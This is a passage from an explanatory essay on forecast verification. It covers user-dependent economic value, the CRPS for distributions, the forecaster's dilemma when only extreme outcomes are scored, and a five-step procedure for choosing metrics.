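One objection to all this is that a forecaster often has many users and can't prepare a separate forecast for each. The conflict between users is real. Suppose a user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss $L$. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather centre, gives the value of a warning system for that user as

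$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, \bar o) - F\alpha(1-\bar o) + H\bar o(1-\alpha) - \bar o}{\min(\alpha, \bar o) - \alpha\bar o}$$

Here $\alpha$ is $C/L$, $\bar o$ is how often the event happens, $H$ is the hit rate, and $F$ is the share of event-free days that had a false alarm. Perfect warnings have a value of 1. The value is 0 if the user would do just as well by always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper.

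Take two invented warning systems for an event that happens on 20% of days:

| | Hit rate | False alarms on quiet days | Value if protection costs 10% of the loss | Value if it costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Eager | 90% | 30% | 0.48 | −0.30 |

Each system is useful to one user and worse than no warnings for the other, so no single score can rank the systems correctly for both users. Airports are like the first user, because missing fog is so costly for them that many false alarms may be worth accepting.

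It is best to give users a probability instead of a yes or no. A user with a ratio of 10% then protects whenever the probability is above 10%, and a user with a ratio of 50% protects only when it is above 50%. For quantities, the forecaster can issue a whole distribution, from which the budget holder takes the mean and the bakery takes its 75% quantile. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy as writing that leaving out the uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

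Distributions need their own metric. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, define as

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

At every threshold $z$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast probability of staying at or below $z$ with the outcome, which is 1 if the value stayed at or below $z$ and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, so they don't have to know who the users are.

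This only partly solves the problem. Separate distributions for each hour don't show which hours will be busy together, so the help line's manager would still need a set of possible days. Some organisations also have to publish a single number, but they can at least state which target it represents, so that users who need a different one know to adjust it.

### Scoring only the extreme periods

Scoring only the days that had a rush, as a user who cares about rushes might want to do, rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma and show it with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows, with a variance of 1/3, and unpredictable noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster predicts the known part, the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it, and a third forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average.

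| | MSE, all cases | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist does about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster, but it does better on the largest outcomes. This is because extreme outcomes usually come from large noise in the same direction, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecasts average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's average 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

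The same selection happens in public life. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. The selection may also affect some of the evidence on weather models. When Decancq and colleagues compared temperature forecasts during extreme heat, FuXi's smooth forecasts lost their lead, and the selection alone would be expected to cause part of that loss.

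Tichy solves this by grouping the cases by forecast instead of by outcome. The evaluator takes all the hours with a forecast of about 70 calls and checks whether they averaged about 70 calls. The extremist fails this test because the outcomes average 0.5 when the forecast is 3. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecast look biased. For example, every supermarket product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so those products will always look over-forecast as a group.

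This checks honesty but doesn't rank forecasts by skill, since a forecaster who always sends the long-run average passes. To rank them, it is better to score every day with a metric that gives large misses the weight the user wants, such as a quantile loss with a high $\tau$. Evaluators can also choose a subset of days by something known beforehand, such as public holidays. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt point-forecast metrics to emphasise extremes, but for distributions they recommend versions of the CRPS that put more weight on high thresholds, again applied to all cases.

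### A procedure

1. State the decision. Write down who will use the forecast, what they will do differently because of it, and what an error in each direction costs them. Rough costs are often enough, as they were for the help line's manager.

2. Choose one primary metric that follows those costs, and tell the forecasters before they start. The announcement should include the details that can change a ranking, such as the period for a total, the window for a shift or the quantile for a stock order. If it is easy to simulate the decision, the cost itself can be the metric.

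3. Add one or two checks for properties that the primary metric ignores. A staffing manager who uses DTW should check the total. A budget holder who uses the daily total should check the sign of the error over many days. More checks than that make it likely that every forecast will win something.

4. Score the shifted baseline on the same days, over many starting dates. If the help line's shifted baseline is Late, Damped has less than half its RMSE. But a manager for whom an unanswered call costs three times as much as an idle slot would have done better on this day by copying yesterday's numbers.

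5. Report each metric separately, with its formula and the baseline's score beside it. If two methods are too close to separate on the primary metric, the choice can rest on other things. Kolassa (2024), in *Beyond accuracy*, lists ease of interpretation, robustness and the computing power a method needs. On the last of these, the shifted baseline is hard to beat.
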